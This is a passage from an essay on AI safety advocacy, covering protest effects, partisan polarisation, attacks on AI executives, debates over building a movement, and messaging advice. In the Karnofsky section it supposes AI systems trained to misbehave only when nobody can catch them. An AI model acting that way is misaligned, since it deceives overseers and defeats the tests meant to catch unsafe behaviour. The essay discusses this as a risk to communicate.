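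Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days. Markus Ostarek and three colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after, and reported in 2024 that support for Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional group, had risen from 50.3% to 52.9%. Support tended to rise among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The study had no comparison group, however, so other climate news that month could have contributed.

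Friends of the Earth was well known in Britain long before Just Stop Oil existed, and anyone can join it. The moderate wing of AI safety consists largely of research institutes and policy groups that most people have never heard of and can't join. Someone who finds AI safety protesters too extreme may have no moderate group to turn to.

### Threats and violence

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from someone who had been associated with Stop AI, a protest group. The group said it was committed to non-violence. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had written online about existential risk, and Transformer says officers reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses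 of other AI executives. Within 48 hours police also arrested two people for shooting at Altman's house. They reportedly had no connection with the first man.

The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". People who worked in AI generally condemned the attack too. Many others on social media were delighted, and one asked where to contribute to the bail fund. People who were appalled had less reason to post a joke, so this enthusiasm is not good evidence that the attack helped anyone's cause.

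The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, had already distanced itself quickly from violent language. It parted with the video producer John Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him as its director of public engagement, after clips surfaced in which he had told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said that he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down. Such distancing helps people tell moderates from radicals, but the press still reported his connection to the organisation.

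Transformer suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a movement that could turn fear into political action. It points out that decades of dire warnings about the climate have not led to frequent attacks on oil executives. The suggestion is plausible, since people who think they can change something lawfully have less reason to turn to violence. But the suspect had already found a campaign group that offered lawful ways to act, and we can't tell from a single case whether a bigger movement would have restrained him or just included more people like him.

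### How a cause acquires a party

Few voters have time to study a policy in detail, and many judge it by what politicians they trust or distrust say about it. Political scientists call this a party cue. In experiments that Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, students judged either a generous or a strict welfare plan. When they knew which party supported a plan, liberals backed even the strict one if Democrats did, and conservatives backed even the generous one if Republicans did. The students believed they had judged the plans on their merits.

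AI advocates most want to avoid repeating the partisan split over climate change. In Gallup polls from the late 1990s, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans said the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans did.

In papers published in 2018 and 2021, Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula looked for the cause in decades of American news coverage. They found that politicians appeared in climate stories more often as the issue became more prominent. Democrats' messages were more common than Republicans' and favoured action more consistently, while Republicans' were for a long time more ambiguous. Republican voters tended to become more sceptical after Democrats appeared more often in the news. Merkley and Stecula concluded that many Republicans were reacting against Democratic leaders, not only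 following their own.

Evidence about timing can't rule out other causes, since the oil industry and conservative media were active in the same years. Still, the conclusion is awkward for advocates, who usually treat a famous politician's support as a success. Al Gore's 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth* taught a large audience about climate change, but it also led them to associate the issue with him. In terms of the awareness and inclination model, he may have raised awareness everywhere while lowering inclination among Republicans.

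### AI risk in American politics

AI had not followed this pattern by the end of 2025. In June of that year, a Pew Research Center survey found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In earlier years, Republicans had been more worried than Democrats. Gallup found that large majorities of both parties favoured safety rules even if they slowed development.

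Politicians did not divide neatly by party either. Vice-President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". But when Republicans in Congress tried that summer to stop states from regulating AI, some of the most effective opponents were on their own side, including the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. In September the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make companies test advanced AI for catastrophic risks.

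Meanwhile, supporters of the industry used the word "doomer" more often. It originally meant someone who expects AI to destroy humanity, but they also apply it to people who want modest safety rules. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. The label creates a stereotype, so a legislator who supports a reporting requirement has to explain that he doesn't think the world is ending. Advocates have reinforced the stereotype by calling the outcome they fear "doom" and asking one another for their "p(doom)", meaning its probability.

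Effective altruism, which paid for much early AI safety research, is also a political burden. The movement has avoided becoming partisan, but both sides distrust it. Transformer cites a former Biden official who told Politico that Silicon Valley regards effective altruists as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", the left-wing senator, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil".

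In 2026 the opposition to AI grew and became harder to place on the political spectrum. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing a podcast interview on the subject, lists unions worried about jobs, social conservatives alarmed by AI companions, environmentalists fighting data centres, and people who object to the federal government overriding state laws. An NBC News poll that spring found that opinion of AI was, on balance, more negative than opinion of ICE, the unpopular immigration enforcement agency.

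Some advocates thought a partisan split was coming anyway. *The current AI strategic landscape*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, describes a contest between the public and experts on one side and corporations and government on the other, as with climate change, and warns that AI was becoming a left-right issue. Senator Bernie Sanders visited Yudkowsky and Soares at their institute in February, and Trump rejected a slowdown that September. If Merkley and Stecula's account applies here, Sanders's support could lose advocates some Republican support, unless people like Bannon and Hawley keep saying similar things. Advocates worried about this should probably put more effort into recruiting Republicans than into adding more Democrats.

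Campaign money could also divide the parties over AI. Venture capitalists and AI executives fund Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Transformer reports that by April 2026 the network had disclosed raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. Both sides fund candidates in both parties, so the spending has so far given voters no clear sign of where each party stands on AI. But each side now has a reason to say the other's support was bought. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to communicate about AI risk as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money".

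The congressional elections of November 2026 are a poor test of whether voters care about AI risk. Super PACs advertise on whatever will move votes in a district, which may be immigration or prices, and many of the candidates they back were already likely to win. The results may matter more for their effect on politicians. A legislator who believes that a colleague lost his seat for supporting an AI bill will be wary of supporting the next one, even if the colleague's voters never heard of the bill.

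### The case against a popular movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI and supports safety policy, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that advocates should not try to organise public concern at all. He thought the growing effort to build a movement would probably do more harm than good, even by its own standards.

He starts from the fact that nobody yet knows which policies will work. If activists had built a movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around rules for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, developments in AI would already have made their demand nearly useless. Experts can drop an outdated demand quickly, but supporters who have marched for it may see a change as betrayal. Britain's campaign to leave the European Union united people with very different motives because its single goal stayed the same. Road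 safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling, but there is no such measure for the risk of extinction from AI.

A movement with changing demands and no visible victories is easy to take over. Most people who dislike AI worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and these concerns are easier to campaign on. Leicht expects them to crowd out the movement's original concern, catastrophic risk. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with laws that do nothing about that risk.

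He also thinks that organising public support would make it less convincing. In his account, senators voted down the ban on state laws because they believed the opposition was genuine. Politicians who hear from 5,000 worried people take the calls as a sign of what many more people think, but they'll stop doing so if they learn that a foundation paid to organise them. Critics could then dismiss even spontaneous concern as astroturf (fake grassroots support).

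Lastly, he expects protesters to damage the experts. He accepts that radicals can help moderates when people see the two as clearly distinct, but thinks people are unlikely to see them that way here, because few know the field well and the same donors may fund both. He would prefer separate groups that each represent a particular constituency, such as artists concerned about copyright. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse.

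Leicht's argument about astroturf is weaker than it looks. Bannon and his allies worked hard to organise opposition to the ban, and Leicht says in a footnote that PauseAI escaped notice only because it contributed so much less. Senators evidently accepted organised support when it came from people whose influence they already had to take into account. This gives AI safety groups a reason not to pose as a grassroots movement, but it does not give anyone else a reason to avoid organising the public.

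### The case for a coalition

People who want a coalition answer that the public will organise whether or not AI safety groups take part. Transformer argues that the field spent years talking to executives and officials in private, and that lobbyists, populists and radicalised individuals have filled the space it left. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, says that Congress will deal with AI one way or another and that the organised groups that take part will shape the law. He thinks safety advocates need allies with power of their own because AI companies will always have more money.

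McCoy regards job losses, surveillance and data centres as "symptoms" and a small group of unaccountable investors and executives as the disease. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* similarly argues that concern about concentrated power can be common ground, and recommends seeking allies in unions, churches and town halls. This concern may be a better basis for a coalition than extinction risk, since a union member can share it without accepting any forecast about superintelligence. But someone who mainly wants power spread more widely might welcome publicly available models that anyone can run, which some people worried about catastrophe want to restrict.

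Supporters can also reply to the fear that other issues will crowd out extinction by pointing to a 2025 poll by Seismic, in which extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. An issue ranked that low has little public attention to lose, but it could still lose the attention of legislators and officials, who now hear about AI risk mainly from specialists.

Baum made an early version of the coalition argument in 2018. He thought advocates should often emphasise present harms, because researchers and policymakers care about them more, and he expected this to help with more advanced AI too. Officials who learned how AI works in order to regulate medical software would understand later systems better. Researchers who came to care about the effects of their current work might go on caring as AI became more powerful, just as norms against slavery and racism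 have lasted. But those norms took generations of struggle to establish, and a company's norms can change when it gets a new chief executive.

A coalition also has to decide what else it stands for. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* separates politics that the mission requires, such as treaties and rules on computing power, from "hobby politics", such as opinions on immigration or the Middle East. Hobby politics makes an organisation less credible to people who disagree. Avoiding it is sensible for a single organisation but harder for a coalition, whose members joined because of their other causes. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes how little connects Hollywood writers on strike over AI with neighbours fighting a data centre.

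The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Leicht wants separate groups to campaign on jobs, art and children, and McCoy thinks the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. Neither expects many people to protest about extinction. They disagree about whether AI safety organisations should join these campaigns openly and whether the campaigns should form a single movement. Leicht's alternative also has the problem he finds in a movement. If donors worried about extinction secretly fund a group that campaigns on children's safety, a journalist will eventually find out, and the group will look more like astroturf than an open alliance would.

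California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is some evidence for his approach. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Encode was one of its sponsors, and it passed without a mass movement behind it. But the law mostly requires transparency, which companies can accept. A binding limit on how powerful AI may become would require the same companies to give up far more, and a few well-regarded groups may not be enough to win one.

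## Advice for advocates, and the dispute over how blunt to be

Drexler and his colleagues were writing advice on what advocates should say by 1987, a year after *Engines of Creation*, and effective altruists and AI safety researchers have since written much more. Most of this advice draws on the writers' own experience. They agree that careless advocacy does harm, but disagree about whether to describe frightening ideas more gently or more bluntly.

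### Strict standards for strange claims

A new field has no journals or established experts to separate serious work from nonsense. Drexler's *Abrupt change, nonsense, nobels, and other topics* (Foresight Institute, 1987) tells readers to start by checking the statements that fall within their own field. Correct statements prove little, because anyone can paraphrase a textbook, but a pattern of clear, major errors suggests careless thinking that probably affects the rest of the work. The essay also tells readers to look for signs of care, such as qualified conclusions, admitted open questions, and a clear line between speculation and established results. It advises them to be stricter with stranger claims, because a field needs discipline to develop.

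Advocates can apply the same list to their own writing, but it is more useful for spotting careless work than careful work that is wrong. Jones found no obvious errors in *Nanosystems* and still doubted that anyone would build the machines. The advice to start with one's own field also worked against Drexler, because chemists started with his chemistry.

The futurist Richard Slaughter objected to this kind of policing in a review of *Engines of Creation* on Foresight International's website. He thought Drexler knew his subject and had been honest about the dangers. But in its documents, the Foresight Institute put as much effort into establishing nanotechnology's scientific basis as into encouraging debate about it. In Slaughter's view, this pre-empted the question of whether anyone needed such a destabilising technology. The institute also warned people against "false ideas" and "flakes,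 fanatics, extremists and crazies". He called this self-defeating, because the institute was inviting the public into a debate whose agenda it had already set.

Drexler could fairly reply that factual errors about chemistry don't broaden the debate. But whether to build assemblers at all is not a question of chemistry, and people who believe a technology is inevitable may dismiss the question as more nonsense. An organisation that promotes an idea should probably let somebody else decide which criticisms of it are serious.

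The institute later advised discussing risks openly, "neither amplifying nor downplaying them" (Jacobstein, 2006, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*). Part of the reason was that outsiders may impose controls on researchers who avoid talking about risks. This advice is hard to follow when nobody knows how large the risk is. According to the same guidelines, engineers could make replicators "arbitrarily safe" with enough layers of controls, and a machine taken out of a molecular factory would be as inert as an unplugged light bulb. Nobody had built the factory or the controls, so a critic could reasonably call this downplaying.

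### Claiming no more than you need

When Peter McCluskey first read *Engines of Creation*, he assumed that a change as large as the one it predicted would take about a century. He didn't seriously doubt this for ten years. In *Thoughts on getting the attention of ordinary people for far-out ideas* (1999), written for a Foresight gathering, he suggested that most people react as he had, comparing the prediction with past changes in technology and deciding that there is no hurry. They have also learned to distrust forecasts of when a technology will arrive.

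McCluskey therefore advised advocates to put less emphasis on revolution and to stop arguing about dates. He argued that they only had to show that it was "unsafe to assume" that a nanotechnology revolution would not happen within 20 years, since a probability of either 50% or 99% was high enough to justify preparing. He suggested getting people's attention by starting with a trend they already accepted, such as Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. He thought a typical person would be more willing to read about why that trend would continue than about an "incredible revolution", since "incredible" also means "not credible".

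McCluskey doubted that words alone would be enough. He knew that Jim Von Ehr, the founder of Zyvex, was betting a lot of his own money that some sort of assembler was possible within a decade. This had impressed McCluskey, but strangers would dismiss it as mere talk if he told them. He thought a public market in Zyvex shares would be more convincing, because investors would be risking money on their opinions.

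Nobody had built an assembler by 2019, so an advocate who had promised one within 20 years would have been wrong. McCluskey's phrase "unsafe to assume" holds up better, for the same reason that someone who warns of a 10% risk loses little trust when a year passes without the event. But people can keep using the phrase long after the evidence has turned against their claim. Advocates who use it should say what would change their minds, such as another decade in which nobody demonstrates the first chemical steps.

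Drexler eventually became more restrained. In 2004 he said that he should have started describing desktop factories sooner, and his 2013 book *Radical Abundance* leaves out the most exciting applications in favour of sober arguments. Foresight Institute's *A bird’s-eye view of half a century of nanotechnology* reports that the writer Phil Bowermaster suggested the earlier battles with Smalley and others had taken their toll. Bowermaster also suspected that no real conversation would begin until the technology's shocks had arrived. If he is right, a sober book may avoid ridicule but still not start the discussion its writer wants.

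### Messages that are risky on their own

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published advice in early 2023 on which messages about AI people should spread. He did not want people to say only that very powerful AI might arrive soon. That message is close to what McCluskey had wanted advocates to say about nanotechnology.

Karnofsky feared that listeners would embrace the promise of AI but ignore the warning, because AI's power is easier to understand than its danger. A friend who hears about both may leave convinced that their own country, or a company they like, must build powerful AI before anyone else does. Karnofsky calls this view the competition frame and contrasts it with the caution frame, which holds that a race could leave everyone worse off. He wrote that he had seen listeners react this way in several significant cases but shouldn't give details,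 so nobody else can check them.

Karnofsky was also wary of saying that AI is dangerous without explaining how, because people who misunderstand a danger may stop worrying for the wrong reason. He imagined a series of alarming incidents that leads companies to train their systems better. The incidents become rarer, and people conclude that the problem is solved. But the training may have taught the systems to misbehave only when nobody can catch them. He compared this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean during a crackdown on drugs because he hid his drug use so well.

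The messages he recommended therefore include reasons for caution. One is that AI could turn against the people who build it, which makes winning a race much less attractive. Others are that good test results may be misleading, and that companies should have to show that a system is safe before releasing it. He wanted listeners to understand the subject well enough to discuss it in detail, so, like supporters of the fidelity model, he preferred repeated conversations to viral posts.

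A detailed explanation might correct the friend's mistake, but the founding of OpenAI suggests that it won't stop someone who understands the danger and expects a rival to build the machine anyway. Detailed explanations also take a lot of effort to follow. One reader complained that Karnofsky's advice relied on five or ten of his other posts for its main concepts, and that many of those relied on further posts.

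### Consulting other people first

80,000 Hours first published its article on accidental harm, by Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel, in 2018. Its simplest advice is to rule out any option that might do serious damage when there is a safer one. An advocate's calculation that a risky campaign would do more good than harm depends on details that are probably wrong, and the advocate is likely to have overrated whichever option looks best.

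Often every promising option has some danger. In that case, 80,000 Hours recommends working in a delicate field for one to three years before leading a project in it, and showing doubtful work to a few people before publishing it. It also recommends avoiding steps that are hard to reverse, such as a media campaign that gives many people their first impression of an idea. In one of its examples, a fundraiser visits every wealthy donor who might be interested, without having thought through the objections. The donors refuse and become less willing to meet the next person with a similar idea. The fundraiser may never learn of this harm, because it happens to someone else.

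Even if each advocate is careful, the group may not be, because when any member can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Bostrom called this the unilateralist's curse. In an example that 80,000 Hours quotes, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

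Suppose ten people are each considering whether to send a message that would do harm, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it helpful. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the chance that at least one of them sends it is 65%.

| People who could send the message | Each has a 1% chance of error | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
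| 50 | 39% | 92% | over 99% |

As a field grows, its members have to become more careful to keep the overall risk the same. If each person has a 5% chance of wrongly sending the message, the chance that at least one of them does so rises from 40% with ten people to 92% with fifty.

80,000 Hours advises people to consult others in the field and to stop if a significant minority expects serious harm. It worries much less about colleagues who merely think a project is useless, since some always will. In the invented example, if at least six of the ten people had to approve the message, the chance that it would be sent would fall from 65% to about one in 7,000.

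Voting also blocks good messages. Suppose a message would help, and each of the ten has a 60% chance of recognising this. If anyone can send it, somebody almost certainly will. If six have to approve, the chance falls to 63%, and if eight do, to 17%. These figures hold only if people make mistakes independently. Members of a small community read the same essays and talk to one another, so they will often be wrong together. This reduces the danger from a lone optimist, but makes their agreement weaker evidence that a message is safe.

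Advice like this can deter too many people from acting. Dalton and Vollmer noticed that discussions of accidental harm tend to turn into a simple verdict on whether starting projects is good or bad, and said they were not telling people to do nothing. 80,000 Hours expects cautious people, who need its warnings least, to take them most seriously. If that happens, careful advocates will say less, and more of what the public hears will come from careless ones.

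### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Drexler and 80,000 Hours both want people to admit what they don't know. Many advocates worry that an audience will take this as weakness, and psychologists have tested whether it does.

In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment or migration, with or without a statement of how uncertain they were. Those who were told about the uncertainty recognized it, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the drop came from describing the uncertainty in words, while giving a numerical range lowered trust very little.

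Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons found something similar in 2018, in 11 studies of people receiving advice about uncertain events. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a probability or a range. People seem to dislike hesitation more than uncertainty. An advocate who says there is a one in four chance of disaster will probably make a better impression than one who says it's hard to know and opinions vary.

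The effect of admitting uncertainty also depends on the type of uncertainty. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed this research in 2020 and found that reporting a margin of error was usually harmless or helpful, while reporting disagreement among scientists tended to have negative effects. In a 2019 experiment by Lauren Howe and colleagues, Americans trusted climate scientists more when a forecast of sea-level rise included a best and a worst case. This benefit disappeared when the scientists added that storm surges made the full consequences impossible to predict. The uncertainty about human extinction from AI is of the kinds that audiences receive less well, because experts disagree about the risk and nobody can calculate a margin of error for it.

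Honesty can also increase trust while making a message less persuasive. In 2021 Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues described a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine to more than 13,000 Danes and Americans. Being open about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered their trust without making them more willing. An advocate who needs a vote this month might therefore lose support by being frank, but wouldn't gain any by being vague.

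### Soares's case for bluntness

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) argues that many people who fear extinction from AI talk to officials about milder problems, and that this doesn't work even as a tactic. Soares published the essay about two and a half months before the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and it is partly an appeal for preorders.

He defines courage as plainly naming the problem that actually worries you. This doesn't require rudeness. He suggests telling a senator that the two of you don't have to agree to work together where your interests overlap. One of his examples of courage is telling someone that AI "is your most likely cause of death", if you believe it. He calls it cowardly to believe this but mention only that terrorists might use AI to make bioweapons, even though that statement is true.

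Soares gives several reasons for being blunt. Listeners notice when speakers are embarrassed, and conclude that the idea is embarrassing. Mild proposals can also look suspicious. An official may doubt that someone who asks only for annual reports really thinks everybody might die, and decide that the real motive is something else, such as protecting big companies from competition. Finally, while the official is thinking about a lesser danger, nobody is telling them about the most important one.

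His best story is about a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest thing they said was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence could begin to wipe humanity out in as little as three years. The guests had clearly misjudged him. But he is only one official, and he had accepted a dinner invitation from people worried about AI, so his views are poor evidence of what other officials think.

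Soares also discusses SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Soares describes it as little more than a requirement to file annual safety reports, though it also required developers to be able to shut their models down. He had advised the drafters to talk openly about extinction. A friend who helped write the bill thought its failure proved this advice wrong, because a slightly weaker bill might have passed, but Soares drew the opposite conclusion. Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance later criticised regulation as if AI were an ordinary young industry, so they had evidently not heard the message about extinction.

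Soares concedes that the same facts fitted both views. When a critic pressed him, he recalled saying at the time that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would have a better effect on the conversation, though he admitted that hindsight might be distorting his memory. SB 53, a modest bill that California later passed, is some evidence for his friend's view, but it doesn't show that modest bills lead to the stronger ones Soares thinks necessary.

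### Objections from people who share the concern

The strongest replies to Soares came from people who also think AI is dangerous. One participant in the discussion of his essay agreed that speakers should be confident, but thought they shouldn't treat a claim as obvious when the listener doesn't find it obvious. He argued that the listener will wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are stupid, and may no longer feel free to ask why the speaker believes the claim. He preferred to state his concerns plainly and say which ones he expected people to find hard to accept. Soares replied that he wasn't asking anyone to pretend or condescend.

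Another objection is that many people in the field don't share Soares's view and can't honestly express it. Someone who puts the risk at 25% may think that a badly designed halt would make things worse. A participant compared calls to stop AI with the Iranian leftists who said that the Shah's regime had to end. They were right in a sense, but much depended on what replaced it. People with this view can still be blunt by stating their own estimate and saying that nobody should take such a risk. According to Gaertig and Simmons's results, giving a number shouldn't in itself make listeners think less of them.

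Some advocates understate the risk to avoid an argument, saying that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention because the stakes are so high. One participant warned that people hear this kind of argument all the time and have learned to ignore it. Soares agreed and said that advocates who retreat to it do a lot of damage. The same problem limits McCluskey's advice, because listeners may hear his "unsafe to assume" as another remote possibility with enormous consequences, when he meant a probability of at least 50%.

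Opponents of bluntness also fear ridicule and lost access. A legislator who finds an adviser absurd may stop meeting with anyone who works on AI safety, just as the donors in 80,000 Hours' example became harder for the next fundraiser to reach. A supporter of Soares answered that advocates can also fail because politicians politely ignore them and the argument never happens. Bluntness makes losing the argument more likely but being ignored less likely, so it looks better for advocates nobody is listening to than for those who already have a minister's attention.

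A former PauseAI staff member had expected people who joined over other issues to come to worry about extinction later, as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But the group got no response when it sent its message to a Facebook group of 80,000 people called "Artists Against Generative AI", and media campaigns about copyright did little better. After about a year, this person decided that every campaign should put extinction first. In the surveys of messages, however, jobs came first and extinction came last. The two findings are compatible if people respond to messages about jobs or art only when the messages come from a group they associate with those subjects.

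Others wanted to go further than Soares and call people who work at AI companies evil. One participant replied that someone can do evil without being evil, and that the label ends conversations that might have changed a person's mind. Another was afraid of being wrong about someone and being unable to make up for it adequately. Baum's preference for messengers whom researchers respect also supports avoiding the label. Soares's definition of courage covers what people say about the danger, so it doesn't require condemning anybody.

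### How people received the book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a direct test of bluntness, because its title states its claim without qualification. Before publication, Soares and Yudkowsky asked many prominent people for endorsements. Soares reports that of about seven national security professionals he approached, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. He and Yudkowsky also reached people through slight personal connections, including the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry, and most of that group offered solid endorsements. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their idea of what people in Washington could say in public.

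Soares acknowledges that few of the celebrities he emailed without an introduction replied, and that most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. None of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would do so publicly. The dispute is largely about officials, so their responses matter. The private praise suggests that bluntness did not drive these members away, but their public silence suggests that they still thought agreeing with him was risky. Endorsing a book also requires little commitment, and someone can recommend it as a contribution to an important debate without believing the title.

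The book came out in September 2025 and reached the *New York Times* best-seller list. Its sales are weak evidence of how the public reacts to blunt warnings, because buyers were self-selected and many had probably followed the writers for years. Soares had also asked supporters to order early so that the book would make the list. The audience at Harvard the following March was self-selected too.

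Reviewers are a better test, because an editor usually chooses them and they have to finish the book. *The Guardian*'s reviewer took the argument seriously and recommended the book, whereas *New Scientist*'s found it readable but fatally flawed, and the reviews in *The New York Times* and *The Atlantic* were scornful. Some of the sharpest criticism came from people close to the cause, including the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, who thought the arguments weak. The book was ridiculed, as cautious advocates had predicted, but it also got far more attention than a cautious book probably would have.

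Blunt advocates have won some support from politicians. ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, tells legislators directly that superintelligence could cause human extinction. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. However, there was no comparison group of parliamentarians who heard a milder message, and supporting a statement commits a politician to very little. One participant in the discussion of Soares's essay thought that opinion in Washington had changed almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares replied that congressional staff were already receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had astonished many people a few months earlier, so improvements in AI could still explain why the staff were receptive.

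### Tested advice, experience and conflicts

Experiments support a few narrow pieces of advice. Advocates can give a number or a range without losing much trust, and caution works better in the main claim than in a separate caveat. A frightening message is more effective when it also tells people what they can do about the danger. None of these experiments involved legislators. The unilateralist's curse follows from its assumptions, but nobody has measured how often it affects advocates for AI safety. The rest of the advice comes from experience or judgement, including 80,000 Hours' lessons from its own history, Karnofsky's undisclosed cases and Soares's dinners.

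Some of the conflicts are easy to resolve. McCluskey's case for preparing now is safer, by Karnofsky's standards, if the advocate adds that the technology could harm whoever builds it first. Advocates can also be blunt while admitting uncertainty. Soares objects to advisers who waver between 25% and 90% in front of an official without mentioning that either figure would be outrageous.

Consulting colleagues and speaking courageously are harder to combine. Soares thinks his colleagues are wrong about how listeners will react, so asking their permission would only repeat their mistake. Supporters of consultation can answer that every overconfident advocate thinks this, and that the whole field suffers if Soares is wrong. An advocate can at least ask colleagues separately whether the message is true and whether it will do harm. Their expertise in AI helps with the first question, but a congressional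 aide may be a better judge of the second.

Researchers could also test officials' reactions directly. In a field experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told about a third of the offices, chosen at random, that the people attending were campaign donors, and those offices were much more likely to send a senior person. An AI safety group could vary its requests in the same way, mentioning extinction in some and only AI-assisted cyberattacks in others, and compare how many meetings each version got. It could then ask the same offices for a second meeting to see whether the blunt version had reduced its access.
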